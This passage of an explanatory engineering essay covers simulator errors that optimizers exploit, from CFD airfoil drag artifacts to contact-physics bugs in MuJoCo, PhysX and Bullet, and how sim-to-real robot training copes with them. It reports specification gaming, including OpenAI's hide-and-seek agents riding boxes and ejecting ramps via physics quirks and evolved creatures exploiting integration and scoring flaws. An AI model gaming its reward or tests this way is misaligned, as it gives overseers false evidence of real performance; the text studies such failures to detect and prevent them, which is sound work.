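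The way the solver started had hidden most of the remaining drag. To save time, each simulation began from the flow around the previous shape. When He and colleagues simulated the finished airfoil from a uniform stream of air, its drag was 72.5 counts, nearly ten times the value from the optimization. Two finer grids gave 69 and 73 counts. Without friction, the equations allow more than one steady flow around the same airfoil, and changing the shape in small steps had kept the solver on a flow with very low drag. The airfoil is still much better than the original in the simulation, but the last 65 counts of its predicted gain depend on the sequence of shapes the search went through.

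In the same comparison, close agreement on the starting airfoil gave little indication of how much the optimized results would differ. The published drag values range from 457 to 482 counts for the starting airfoil and from 25 to 297 counts for the optimized airfoils from the ten other groups. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the solvers, the grids and the range of shapes each group allowed, so solver error accounts for only part of the spread.

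In *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, Adler, Gray and Martins measured what an engineer loses by choosing the wrong simulator. They ran more than 500 airfoil optimizations with two programs, XFOIL and ADflow. XFOIL is fast and predicts where the boundary layer becomes turbulent, but it cannot represent shock waves. ADflow solves the RANS equations and can represent shocks, but in this study it treated the whole boundary layer as turbulent.

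XFOIL's simple correction for speed produced airfoils that performed well up to Mach 0.65. Above that, shocks formed on the airfoils. At Mach 0.8, Adler and colleagues found in ADflow simulations that the airfoil optimized with XFOIL had more than four times the drag of the one optimized with ADflow. XFOIL's designs changed little with Mach number because nothing in its equations penalized shocks.

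At low speed, the advantage reversed. Airfoils optimized with XFOIL had 20 to 25 counts less drag than those optimized with ADflow when XFOIL evaluated both. Their shapes kept the flow smooth for longer, a benefit that does not exist in a fully turbulent simulation. Such a simulation would not have shown a benefit from Drela's bumps either, because it contains no smooth layer to separate and form a bubble. Leaving physics out of a simulator can therefore hide real improvements as well as create false ones.

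The low-speed result is less certain than the result at Mach 0.8, because XFOIL both produced and evaluated the winning designs. As the Reynolds number (which increases with an aircraft's size and speed) rose, XFOIL's airfoils became thicker to delay turbulence. Above a Reynolds number of about 10 million, in the middle of the range for airliners, Adler and colleagues expect the flow around these thick shapes to separate in ways that XFOIL would not capture, so they recommend modelling the start of turbulence mainly below that value. When they set XFOIL to treat the boundary layer as turbulent from the leading edge, it produced airfoils similar to ADflow's at most Reynolds numbers, which suggests that this assumption caused most of the difference.

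### Simulating the larger eddies

Large eddy simulation relies less on a turbulence model because it computes the larger eddies over time and approximates only the smallest. In *Adjoint-based trailing edge shape optimization of a transonic turbine vane*, Talnikar and Wang (2020) used it to optimize the rear edge of a vane that directs hot gas onto a turbine's blades, aiming to reduce both the pressure lost in the flow and the heat reaching the vane. Gourdain had earlier found that large eddy simulation predicts the heat transfer on a similar vane much more accurately than RANS.

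Simulating the flow in time steps brings back a problem with gradients that steady simulations avoid. Turbulence is chaotic, so a tiny change in the vane's shape soon leads to a completely different pattern of eddies. The average pressure loss may hardly change, but an adjoint calculation follows the sensitivity of the individual eddies, which grows exponentially with the length of the run. Running the simulation longer to get a better average therefore makes the gradient worse. Talnikar and Wang added artificial viscosity to the adjoint equations wherever the solution was growing fastest, which keeps the gradient finite but makes it slightly inaccurate.

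The score is also noisy, because each run covers a limited time. In Talnikar and Wang's runs, the averages had a standard error of about 5 per cent. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the running time, so cutting this one to 0.5 per cent would take runs about 100 times as long. Talnikar and Wang used a search method designed for noisy scores and described the edge with only four independent variables. An engineer who picks the best of many such runs also has to allow for the optimizer's curse.

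Even this simulation has errors that may vary with the shape. To save time, Talnikar and Wang used a grid near the wall about ten times as coarse as is usually recommended. On the original vane, their results agreed with measurements better than those of an earlier simulation on a finer grid, perhaps because the two simulations treated the smallest eddies differently. If the agreement came from errors cancelling out, those errors might not cancel on a vane with a different shape.

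Engineers can save compute by optimizing with a turbulence model and running large eddy simulations of only the starting and final shapes. If the improvement largely disappears in these two long runs, the gain was false. If it survives, the turbulence model is unlikely to have created it, although both kinds of simulation may still omit surface roughness, wing bending or unsteady winds.

### What a wind-tunnel test can confirm

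A wind tunnel uses real air instead of a turbulence model, but the engineer still has to choose the test conditions. If Drela's simulator was right, testing his two-bump airfoil only at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 would have confirmed its low drag there and missed the drag penalty between them. The most informative tests of an optimized wing are therefore at conditions the optimizer did not sample, with the original wing tested in the same tunnel for comparison.

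Levert-Beaulieu tested a wing with tubercles, bumps along the leading edge like those on a humpback whale's flippers, in a wind tunnel. An adjoint-based optimizer had adjusted their shape to reduce drag at Mach 0.83 and zero angle of attack (pointing straight into the wind). In the tunnel, a tubercled wing had up to 6 per cent less drag than the same wing with a straight leading edge.

The optimizer only partly designed the tested wing. Levert-Beaulieu described the shape it had reached after ten steps with a simple power curve with an exponent of 0.75. He then varied the curve in a separate series of simulations and tested a wing with an exponent of 0.20. The test therefore supports the flow simulator's prediction that a well-shaped tubercle reduces drag, but it is weaker evidence on whether an optimizer's unedited output would transfer.

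The 6 per cent is also the largest reduction he measured, and it occurred at very low angles of attack. The wing had a symmetric cross-section, which produces no lift when it points straight into the wind. An airliner's wing must carry the aircraft's weight, and the shock waves that form on it under that load are stronger and in different places. It would take another test to find out whether the tubercles would still reduce drag under those conditions.

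## Simulated creatures that live off errors in time-stepping and contact

The flow around a cruising wing is nearly steady, but a walking or swimming creature's motion keeps changing, so its simulator has to step forward through time. Each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before. Most such simulators treat the creature as a set of rigid parts connected by joints. At each step, the simulator calculates the forces, updates speeds and positions, and pushes apart any parts that overlap. Optimizers have found exploits in all three operations.

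### Energy from twitching

Karl Sims's 1994 creatures were made of connected blocks, which evolved together with the small neural networks that turned their joints. Sims scored the swimmers on speed. Some of them twitched, which Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, attribute to explicit Euler, the method he first used to simulate motion. This method calculates speeds and forces at the start of each time step and holds them constant until the end.

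A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let x be its position, v its velocity, h the time step and ω the rate at which it swings, in radians per second. Explicit Euler gives

x_new = x + hv and v_new = v − hω²x.

For a weight of 1 kg, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

E_new = (1 + ω²h²) × E.

The energy should stay constant, but it grows with every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing with ω = 1 gains 1 per cent in a second. At ω = 10, about one and a half swings per second, the energy grows 2.7-fold in a second, and at ω = 30 it grows about 5,500-fold. Small parts can gain energy fastest because they can swing faster. On the same spring, a part with a hundredth of the mass swings ten times as fast.

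Water resistance hides the error at low speed. Suppose drag removes energy at a rate of 0.5 per second. Explicit Euler adds energy at a rate of about ω²h, so with a time step h of 0.01 seconds, the two balance when ω is about 7 radians per second. Strokes slower than this lose energy, as they should, while faster ones gain it. Sims's creatures drove their joints with motors instead of springs, so this is only a simplified model, but it fits the report that the method worked well for typical motion. Sims could have watched many ordinary swimmers without noticing a problem.

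After he patched the simulator, evolution found other ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics.

### Energy from overlapping bodies

Penalty contact is a simple way to keep bodies apart. It lets them overlap a little and adds a stiff spring to push them out. If a 1 kg body hits the floor at 10 metres per second, a real spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre would stop it after about 3 centimetres. In a simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds, the body sinks 10 centimetres before the spring's force is first applied. The spring then holds 500 joules, although the body arrived with 50.

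The error grows in the next step because the simulator applies the force, now 10,000 newtons, for the whole step. The body leaves the floor at 90 metres per second with 4,050 joules. With steps of 0.001 seconds, its energy on leaving would be within about 1 per cent of the correct value, slightly above or below depending on when in a step it landed.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, because it estimated that they were more stable. Evolution cut the robots down to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between time steps, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. Cheney's group increased the damping at the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed the rule for the time step. The old rule had let evolution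 increase the simulator's error by changing a design variable, the number of cells.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in collision handling that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Corners are still difficult to simulate. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes Kenny Erleben's comparison of eight methods for finding contact points and the directions in which surfaces push, none of which gave correct results in every test.

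In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The reward favoured hiders who stayed out of sight and seekers who saw them. Seekers learned to climb onto a box, grab it and ride it over the hiders' walls. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when off the ground, with no opposite force on whatever they stood on. OpenAI left this rule in place, and the hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes down first. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to get ramps out of the arena so seekers couldn't use them.

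*EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post from a research group at the University of Tsukuba, describes a more recent case. A student was evolving soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The best score rose over the generations and levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The supervisor asked for a video, which showed the robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post does not identify the bug or describe a fix.

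Some odd creatures exploit the scoring rule rather than an error in the simulator. Sims scored his first land creatures on average speed over ten seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault. Real bodies of that shape would fall too, so the fault was in the score. Sims corrected it by letting each body settle before he started measuring.

### Contact as a choice between conditions

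Many current simulators avoid the stiff spring by using complementarity conditions, which require at least one of two quantities to be zero. For contact, the two quantities are the gap between the bodies and the force pushing them apart:

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0.

Bodies exert force on each other only when there is no gap between them. For the falling body above, the simulator computes the force that leaves it exactly on the floor at the end of the step. If the body is already touching the floor, that force is 1,000 newtons for 0.01 seconds, which stops the body without storing any energy.

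Overlaps can still occur, for instance when the simulator misses a collision. To remove a 10-centimetre overlap in one step of 0.01 seconds, the simulator must push the body outward at 10 metres per second, which gives a 1 kg body 50 joules of energy from nothing. Beker and colleagues explain that Bullet and ODE, two widely used simulators, therefore let users remove only a fraction of the overlap in each step. Removing half the overlap in one step would still add 12.5 joules.

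Friction adds a second choice, between sticking and sliding. Under Coulomb's law, the friction force can be at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The contact sticks if friction is below this limit. If it slides, friction is at the limit and points against the motion. Each contact can therefore stick, slide or separate, which gives 81 combinations for four feet and 531,441 for twelve contact points. The simulator can't work out each contact separately, because the force at one foot changes the motion at the others.

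### Motions with no solution, or with two

Painlevé's sliding rod, mentioned earlier, shows how these two conditions can conflict. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, write the upward acceleration of the rod's lower tip as

b + p × f,

where f is the upward force from the floor and b is the acceleration the tip would have without it. Normally p is positive, so a push from the floor moves the tip up. But the floor's push also creates friction. If the tip slides ahead of the rod, like chalk pushed across a blackboard, friction turns the rod in a way that drives the tip down. For a uniform rod of 1 kg at about 63 degrees to the floor, their equations give

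p = 1.6 − 1.2μ.

For the tip to stay on the floor, its acceleration must be zero, so f = −b/p. If the rod is not yet turning, b is just gravity, −9.8. The force is then 9.8 newtons when μ = 0.5 and 245 newtons when μ = 1.30. Raising μ by about another 2 per cent, to 1.33, multiplies the force by ten, to 2,450 newtons.

Above μ = 4/3, p is negative, so an upward force from the floor accelerates the tip downward. If b is also negative, the tip falls through the floor without a force and falls faster with one, so the equations have no solution. If the rod turns fast enough to make b positive, the equations have two solutions. The tip can lift off with no force, or it can stay on the floor with a force of −b/p.

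Champneys and Várkonyi call this a failure of the theory, since real bodies deform slightly and something definite happens to them. They also link the paradox to the way chalk and robot arms judder when pushed over a rough surface. The uniform rod's threshold, a friction coefficient of 4/3, is unusually high, but by their formula it falls to 0.66 for a rod of the same length and mass with 30 per cent of the resistance to turning. An optimizer that can redistribute a body's mass can therefore bring the paradox within the range of ordinary materials. Reaching it in motion is harder, because a falling uniform rod lifts off before p reaches zero unless μ is above about 1.54.

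The light field in the one-cell example also grew without limit near resonance, but its equation had exactly one solution on either side of the peak, and a known amount of absorption would limit the field. The rod's rigid-body equations put no limit on the force as p approaches zero. An engineer who knows the friction coefficient to within 2 per cent therefore has no useful bound on the force, and past the threshold there may be no exact solution to measure an error against.

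Hard contact with Coulomb friction is ill-defined in continuous time, but a simulator still has to return a motion. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), a simulator for graphics processors, therefore treats the contact force as an average over the time step. Even with time steps, more than one motion can satisfy the contact conditions. Beker and colleagues note that the result can then depend on the program's starting guess or on the order in which it updates the contacts. Two programs could therefore give the same creature different scores without either having a bug.

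### What current simulators give up

The exact contact conditions are slow to solve, so most simulators solve altered versions of them. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) implemented the main versions in one framework and compared them in *Contact Models in Robotics*. The table combines their results with the classification by Beker and colleagues. The last column is inferred from the errors, not from recorded exploits.

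| Contact rule | Simulators | Error | What an optimizer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction limit shaped like a pyramid | ODE, DART, PhysX, Bullet | Friction depends on direction | Extra grip along a diagonal |
| Convex version of the exact conditions, usually softened | MuJoCo, Drake, Chrono | Sliding bodies lift off; softening adds overlap and creep | Lift from sliding; drift on slopes that should hold |
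| RaiSim's own rule | RaiSim | Friction doesn't exactly oppose sliding | Sliding that costs too little energy |
| Exact conditions | Siconos, Dojo, Simple, Kamino | None in the rule, but the solver may fail to converge | Bodies the solver can't handle |

The friction pyramid replaces the circular limit on friction with a polygon, often a square. At the corners of the square, friction can exceed its proper limit, giving a foot that pushes along a diagonal up to 41 per cent more grip. Friction on a sliding body also tends to point towards a corner instead of directly against the motion. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube that should have slid in a straight line veered sideways.

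The convex version drops one term from the exact conditions, which turns them into an optimization problem that standard methods solve reliably. Without that term, a sliding body rises until its height above the floor is

time step × μ × sliding speed.

At 1 metre per second with μ = 0.5, the gap between a sliding body and the floor is 0.5 millimetres for time steps of 0.001 seconds and 5 millimetres for steps of 0.01 seconds. While the body rises, the upward force returns the energy that friction takes, so a creature that drags its feet could turn sliding into small hops. The same error can make performance look worse. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (2024) describes a simulated sphere that should have kept accelerating, but its speed levelled off because the false upward motion pressed it against a plane above.

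MuJoCo and Drake also soften the contact, which guarantees a unique answer in every step, even where the exact conditions have none. As a result, bodies sink into each other in proportion to the force between them, and static friction disappears. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slowly slips down however hard the fingers squeeze. This creep would hinder an optimizer looking for a firm grasp, but one maximizing distance could use it to slide a body down a slope on which it should stand still. Le Lidec and colleagues say MuJoCo's softening has no physical justification and serves only to make the equations easier to solve. They consider Drake's more physical.

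The two papers classify RaiSim differently. Beker and colleagues list it with the exact conditions, but warn that their table gives only the nearest match for each simulator. Le Lidec and colleagues tested their own version of RaiSim's published method, because its code is closed, and found that sliding contacts lost less energy than they should.

Even a correct contact rule can produce wrong forces if the solver stops before it has found the answer. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a one-gram cube. Methods that update one contact at a time reached their limit of 10,000 iterations and returned forces that broke the contact conditions, whichever version of those conditions they were solving. Methods that treat all the contacts together succeeded. A robot with fixed parts may never come near such a mass ratio, but an optimizer that chooses the sizes of the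 parts, as Sims's did, can move towards it if the resulting errors raise the score.

### Whether these are only bugs

Programmers can prevent many of the recorded exploits, which suggests that they were ordinary bugs and that we can learn little from them about the physics of contact. The clearest example is explicit Euler, which programmers can replace with symplectic Euler without extra computation. Symplectic Euler updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. With ω = 10 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the spring's energy then varies by about 5 per cent but does not grow over time. Beker and colleagues say that most simulation frameworks now use this method, so Sims's swimmers would gain little from slow twitching today.

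This protection ends when ωh exceeds 2, where symplectic Euler becomes unstable. The contact spring in the earlier example has ω = 316, so steps of 0.01 seconds give ωh = 3.2, and the body leaves the floor at 90 metres per second even with this method. Smaller steps allow a higher ω, but making them ten times smaller makes the simulation take about ten times as long. An optimizer that can make parts lighter or joints stiffer can also raise ω past the new limit, where the score is no longer protected.

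An energy check takes less computation. After each step, the simulator compares the creature's total energy with its previous energy plus the work its motors did, and rejects the run if the difference is too large. This would catch the bouncing body and probably most flying robots. It would miss errors that create no energy, such as extra grip along a diagonal or sliding that loses less energy than it should.

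Linear elasticity simulations also had a bug that needed repair, the checkerboard, but more can be proved about that repair than about those for contact. With a density filter, good designs on finer grids provably approach a good design for the exact equations. Contact with friction has no comparably general guarantee, because the exact problem may have several solutions or none. Smaller time steps do reduce some errors. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the error in a dragged cube's path under the convex version was proportional to the time step. But Beker and colleagues cite a result by Stewart and Anitescu that, with Coulomb friction, the error in a simulation's gradient may not shrink to zero however small the steps become. Smoothing the friction law can restore convergence if the steps are small enough compared with the smoothing.

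Simulator developers also accept some of these errors deliberately. *CLASH* (2026) describes the changes to the contact conditions as trading accuracy for speed, and argues that the results are still a useful approximation that real data can correct. This is reasonable for a robot whose design is fixed, but riskier when an optimizer can change the body, because real data from one body may not correct the simulation errors that arise with the next.

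Stories chosen because they are surprising can't show how often optimizers exploit contact errors, and they may miss the less visible exploits. A robot that flies away is obvious on video, but one that walks normally and gets a tenth of its speed from its feet sinking into the floor would look like a success. To find such cases, researchers would have to rerun every winning creature with smaller time steps and in a second simulator, and report how much each score fell.

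## Robots trained in rigid-body simulators that work in reality

Engineers now train legged robots by reinforcement learning in rigid-body simulators, and many of the resulting policies make the real robots walk. These simulators use the same altered contact rules that evolved creatures exploited. The policies transfer partly because the rules are more accurate for ordinary walking than the exploits suggest, and partly because the training stops policies from depending on the rules' errors.

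### How far simulated impacts differ from real ones

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three simulators with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each simulator, they chose the friction, stiffness and damping that best fit the tosses.

| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
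|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Shorter time steps did not improve the predictions, so the errors probably come from the contact rules. Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little. This usually made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and settled on a different face. The tosses that all three simulators got wrong often involved an edge or corner striking the table.

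Acosta and colleagues also measured the friction coefficient directly, by tilting the surface, and got 0.18. None of the fitted values matches this measurement, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. The fitted coefficient seems to make up for other errors in each contact rule.

*Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) reports a more controlled test. A robot dropped a flat plastic object 2,000 times between two lubricated sheets of glass, which kept its motion in a plane, and 1,718 of the recordings passed the quality checks. Each impact gives the object an impulse, a sudden change of momentum with an upward and a sideways part. Any impulse is physically possible if it pushes rather than pulls, prevents overlap and adds no energy. A rigid contact rule picks one of these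 using two numbers, a friction coefficient and a coefficient of restitution, which sets how much the object bounces.

Fazeli and colleagues tested six such rules. Each could reproduce only 36 to 46 per cent of the measured impulses, even when the researchers chose the two numbers separately for each drop after measuring it. None could produce backspin, in which the point of contact reverses its sliding direction. Measurement noise may explain some of the misses, especially when the point of contact was directly below the object's centre of mass, where a rule can produce only a very narrow range of impulses.

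One rule gave the best prediction on 31 per cent of the drops, more often than any other, but it also gave the worst on 30 per cent. Another rule was best on 25 per cent and never worst. An engineer who plans to optimize should probably prefer the second, because a search can find the impacts that the first gets badly wrong.

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared several simulators with motion-capture recordings of a robot arm and also found significant discrepancies in some areas, so the errors are not limited to falling objects.

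Simulators did better on a task closer to walking. Acosta and colleagues recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and simulated the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the pelvis's vertical velocity well, and their accuracy was similar across a wide range of contact stiffness and damping. Most of the landings they reproduced poorly were on the rear of the feet, where the simulated robot twisted too much. A real foot touches the ground over an area, so friction can resist twisting, but the simulators represented contact at single points.

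These landings are encouraging, but they test only part of what a walking policy needs from a simulator. Errors have little time to build up in fifty milliseconds. The simulators also received the torques measured at the motors, so the comparison left out any difference between commanded and delivered torque.

### Making unreliable features useless

A simulator needs to be accurate only about the features a controller relies on. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) bases a method called minimal simulation on this idea. The engineer chooses a small set of features that are enough for the task, models them roughly, and randomly varies everything else in the simulator from one trial to the next. A controller's score is its average over several trials, so a controller that depends on the other features does badly in some trials and scores lower than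 one that ignores them. The engineer also varies the modelled features slightly, so that controllers tolerate errors in the model.

The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi's group added extra noise at the same level in every trial. Evolution produced controllers that used the noise and failed on the real robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of modelling the junction, his simulator moved the robot to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall, once it had gone far enough down the first. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. When the infrared sensors picked up that part of the wall, they returned high readings in some trials, low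 in others and random in the rest. Jakobi also varied the corridor width, the starting angle, the sensor range and a steering error that made the robot drift to one side.

The simulator took about 300 lines of code. An evolutionary run took four hours in the simulator and would have taken 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one of the evolved controllers 60 times in a real maze, and it turned the right way every time. A third of these trials used corridors 11 centimetres wide, slightly narrower than any in the simulation.

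In Jakobi's second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. Researchers at Sussex University had already evolved controllers for this task directly on the robot. At best these controllers were about 80 per cent reliable, and they failed if someone opened the blinds. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, they depended on the conditions of the laboratory. Jakobi's simulator specified only that the walls looked darker than the shapes, and treated what the camera saw of the floor and ceiling as filler. He reports that controllers evolved this way were extremely robust, even under flickering lamps that had made the earlier ones fail completely.

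The method depends on the engineer finding every part of the simulation that has no basis in reality, and Jakobi warns that these parts can be hard to spot. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

### How randomization changes the search

Domain randomization applies the same idea to modern simulators. Each training trial draws a set of physical parameters ξ, such as friction, masses and motor strength, from ranges chosen by the engineer. If P(π, ξ) is the simulated score of policy π with those parameters, the optimizer has to

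maximize over π the average over ξ of P(π, ξ).

Suppose an ordinary gait scores 10 in every simulator, while an exploit scores 50 in the simulators where it works and zero in the rest. The exploit has the higher average score only if it works in more than a fifth of the simulators. With only one simulator, it scores higher if it works there.

Averaging scores across simulators gives much less protection against exploits when scores have no upper limit. An exploit that scores 1,000 where it works and zero elsewhere beats a policy that scores 10 everywhere if it works in just over 1 per cent of the simulators. Optimizing for the worst case, as in the robust design of shells, would prevent this but make the policy more cautious. Engineers can also limit the score, for example by rewarding a walking robot for matching a requested speed. Extra speed from a contact error then adds nothing to the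 score, whereas Sims's swimmers scored higher with every increase in speed.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters protects against wrong parameter values but only indirectly against wrong equations, because all the sampled simulators share the same equations. For example, the convex contact rule from the previous section makes a sliding body lift off the floor. Sampling the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0 changes how high the body rises, but it still rises in every simulator. A policy that uses this lift would keep its advantage throughout training.

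The ranges can also miss a simulator's best-fitting value. An engineer who measured the cube's friction as 0.18 and varied it by 30 per cent would cover 0.13 to 0.23. That range includes the best-fitting value for MuJoCo but not those for Drake or Bullet. In Fazeli and colleagues' experiment, a ramp test measured friction as 0.3, while the fitted values for the six rules lay between 0.06 and 0.12. Varying the measured value by 50 per cent would have missed all six.

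Acosta and colleagues point out that engineers rarely randomize contact parameters other than friction. They suggest that reasonably accurate simulated impacts may therefore have helped walking policies succeed. Their Cassie results fit this view, since the landings hardly depended on the exact stiffness and damping.

An early experiment by OpenAI measured how much randomization helps a policy transfer to reality. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, stopping each trial at 50 successes in a row. The policy trained with randomization had a median of 50 successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand. A policy trained without any randomization had a median of zero on the real hand.

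### Motors, violent motion and feedback

A simulated motor can deliver any requested torque at once, but a real one responds late and has limits. Suppose a joint is moving when it should be still, and the policy slows it in proportion to its velocity v, with strength k. If the motor responds after a delay τ, the motion follows

dv/dt = −k × v(t − τ).

The joint settles only if the gain k times the delay τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Without a delay, a larger k always stops the joint sooner, so the optimizer tends to keep raising it. At k = 200 per second, a real delay of 10 milliseconds gives kτ = 2, and the joint shakes harder and harder.

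Engineers can fit a motor model to measurements. They move the real joints, record the commands, positions, velocities and torques, and train a small neural network to predict the torque from the recent history of the other three. The simulator then uses this network in place of the ideal motor. A group at ETH Zurich did this in 2019 for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ideal motors could not take a step on the real robot without falling, while policies trained with the fitted model walked. The contact rule was the same in both cases, so contact was not the main obstacle to transfer in that robot.

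Most training rewards also subtract a penalty for large torques or abrupt changes in the commands. This protects the hardware and keeps the policy away from motions that the simulator handles badly. In the earlier example of a 1 kg body hitting a springy floor at 10 metres per second, coarse time steps created 450 joules of false energy. At half a metre per second, the same time steps create about 1 joule. If errors grow with speed, a penalty on violent motion works much like the pessimistic score described earlier, which subtracts an estimate of the error. If the penalty is too large, the robot gets the highest reward by standing still.

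Feedback keeps the remaining errors from accumulating. Suppose a simulator omits a small sideways slip, so that each real step carries the robot 1 centimetre further to the left than predicted. A robot that replays a fixed sequence of movements will be a metre off course after 100 steps. If it instead measures its offset and corrects half of it at every step, the offset never exceeds 2 centimetres, even though the simulator's prediction for each step is just as wrong.

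*Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper and de Croon, 2017) studies controllers that issue higher-level commands and leave a conventional feedback loop to carry them out. For example, a flying robot's policy might output a target velocity, and the loop adjusts the rotors until the robot reaches it. The simulator then needs to predict how well the loop follows a command, which is usually easier than predicting the effect of each rotor speed.

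### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The methods so far treat the whole simulator as unreliable. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) instead gives the optimizer information about the simulator's limits. Its transferability function takes a description of a controller's behaviour and returns a score for how well the simulation should match reality.

To learn this function, engineers run a few controllers on the real robot, measure how far each one's behaviour departs from the simulation, and fit a regression to the results. The evolutionary search then looks for controllers with both a high simulated score and high predicted transferability. Suppose one gait moves at 30 centimetres per second in simulation, but similar gaits have fallen short by 20 on the real robot. Another moves at 22 in simulation, and similar gaits have fallen short by 3. The second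 gait is the better choice, although it is slower in simulation.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) uses this approach to build a collection of walking gaits while limiting physical tests. But the transferability function is fitted to a small sample, so it can be wrong about gaits unlike those tested. A search that rewards high predicted transferability will tend to find gaits that the function overrates, so engineers need to keep testing new gaits as the search continues.

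### When the simulator fails a good policy

Contact errors can also make a good policy look bad. Large neural networks now control many robots that handle objects, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers compare these networks on simulated benchmarks. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues recorded every physics step of such tests to find out why policies failed.

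In one test, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The PhysX simulator had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's wall. In similar cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the surfaces were typically 15 millimetres apart. A fixed threshold in the collision code made it mishandle the small triangles that form a thin wall. PhysX then removed the whole false overlap in one step, which threw the object out.

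Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket without a robot, in 300 slightly different positions. The can flew out in 91 per cent of them in PhysX and 5 per cent in MuJoCo. Giving PhysX more iterations to solve the contact equations roughly doubled the can's exit speed, presumably because the solver removed the false overlap more completely.

On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included a contact error of this kind. With a smaller threshold to fix the error, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, up from 89. On 39 other tasks, the fix made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 trials, compared with 721 before.

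A less direct fix, limiting how fast PhysX could push objects apart, also slowed the ejections. But when the limit stayed on for whole trials, LingBot-VA's success at placing objects in a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

No optimizer was searching for contact errors during these tests. A policy trained by trial and error in the faulty simulator might learn to avoid thin-walled containers, or to release objects in an odd way that didn't trigger the fault. On a different benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found another error that an optimizer might be more likely to exploit. Objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened, so a policy rewarded for moving objects could learn to carry them without gripping them.

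Simulated tests can rank policies usefully despite such errors. On one benchmark, Zhou and colleagues compared eight policies' success rates in simulation with their success on real robots. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Correcting for contact errors did not change the order of any two policies that had real results. However, the simulated success rates ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and policies that far apart are easier to rank than close competitors.

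In a separate comparison, the repaired simulator ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original simulator had ranked a policy called HyVLA first. This agreement is weaker evidence for the repair than it seems, because HyVLA succeeded in 94 of 100 trials after the repair, against 98 for LingBot-VA, but also reached 98 per cent in 200 further trials.

### Tasks that still transfer badly

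Feedback cannot help when a brief impact determines the outcome before the robot can respond. The cube and drop experiments suggest that behaviors would transfer badly from these simulators if they relied on bouncing a thrown object into place, striking it with a corner, or using friction to reverse its spin. Turning an object within the hand is also difficult, because the fingers repeatedly make and break contact and a single slip can make the robot drop it. Mistakes in walking are easier to correct, because a robot that places a foot slightly wrong usually has time to adjust with its next step.

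The robot's fixed body also helps, because it keeps the search away from the extreme proportions discussed in the previous section.

### What caution and tuning cost

Randomization can make a policy slower than the real robot needs it to be. Suppose a robot falls whenever its speed exceeds 4μ metres per second, where μ is the friction coefficient, and that its score is its speed if it stays up and zero if it falls. On a real floor with μ = 0.8, it could run at up to 3.2 metres per second. If training draws μ evenly from 0.4 to 1.2, the average score at speed v, for speeds from 1.6 to 4.8, is

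v × (1.2 − v/4) / 0.8,

which is highest at 2.4 metres per second. The policy gives up a quarter of the possible speed but still falls in a quarter of the simulators. A policy that must never fall in any of them can run at only 1.6. With a narrower range of 0.7 to 0.9, the best speed is 2.8, but that policy would fall on a wet floor where μ is 0.5.

A policy with memory can avoid some of this loss. It can start with cautious steps, estimate from them how slippery the floor is, and then speed up. This works only if the simulator reproduces the signs of slipping roughly correctly.

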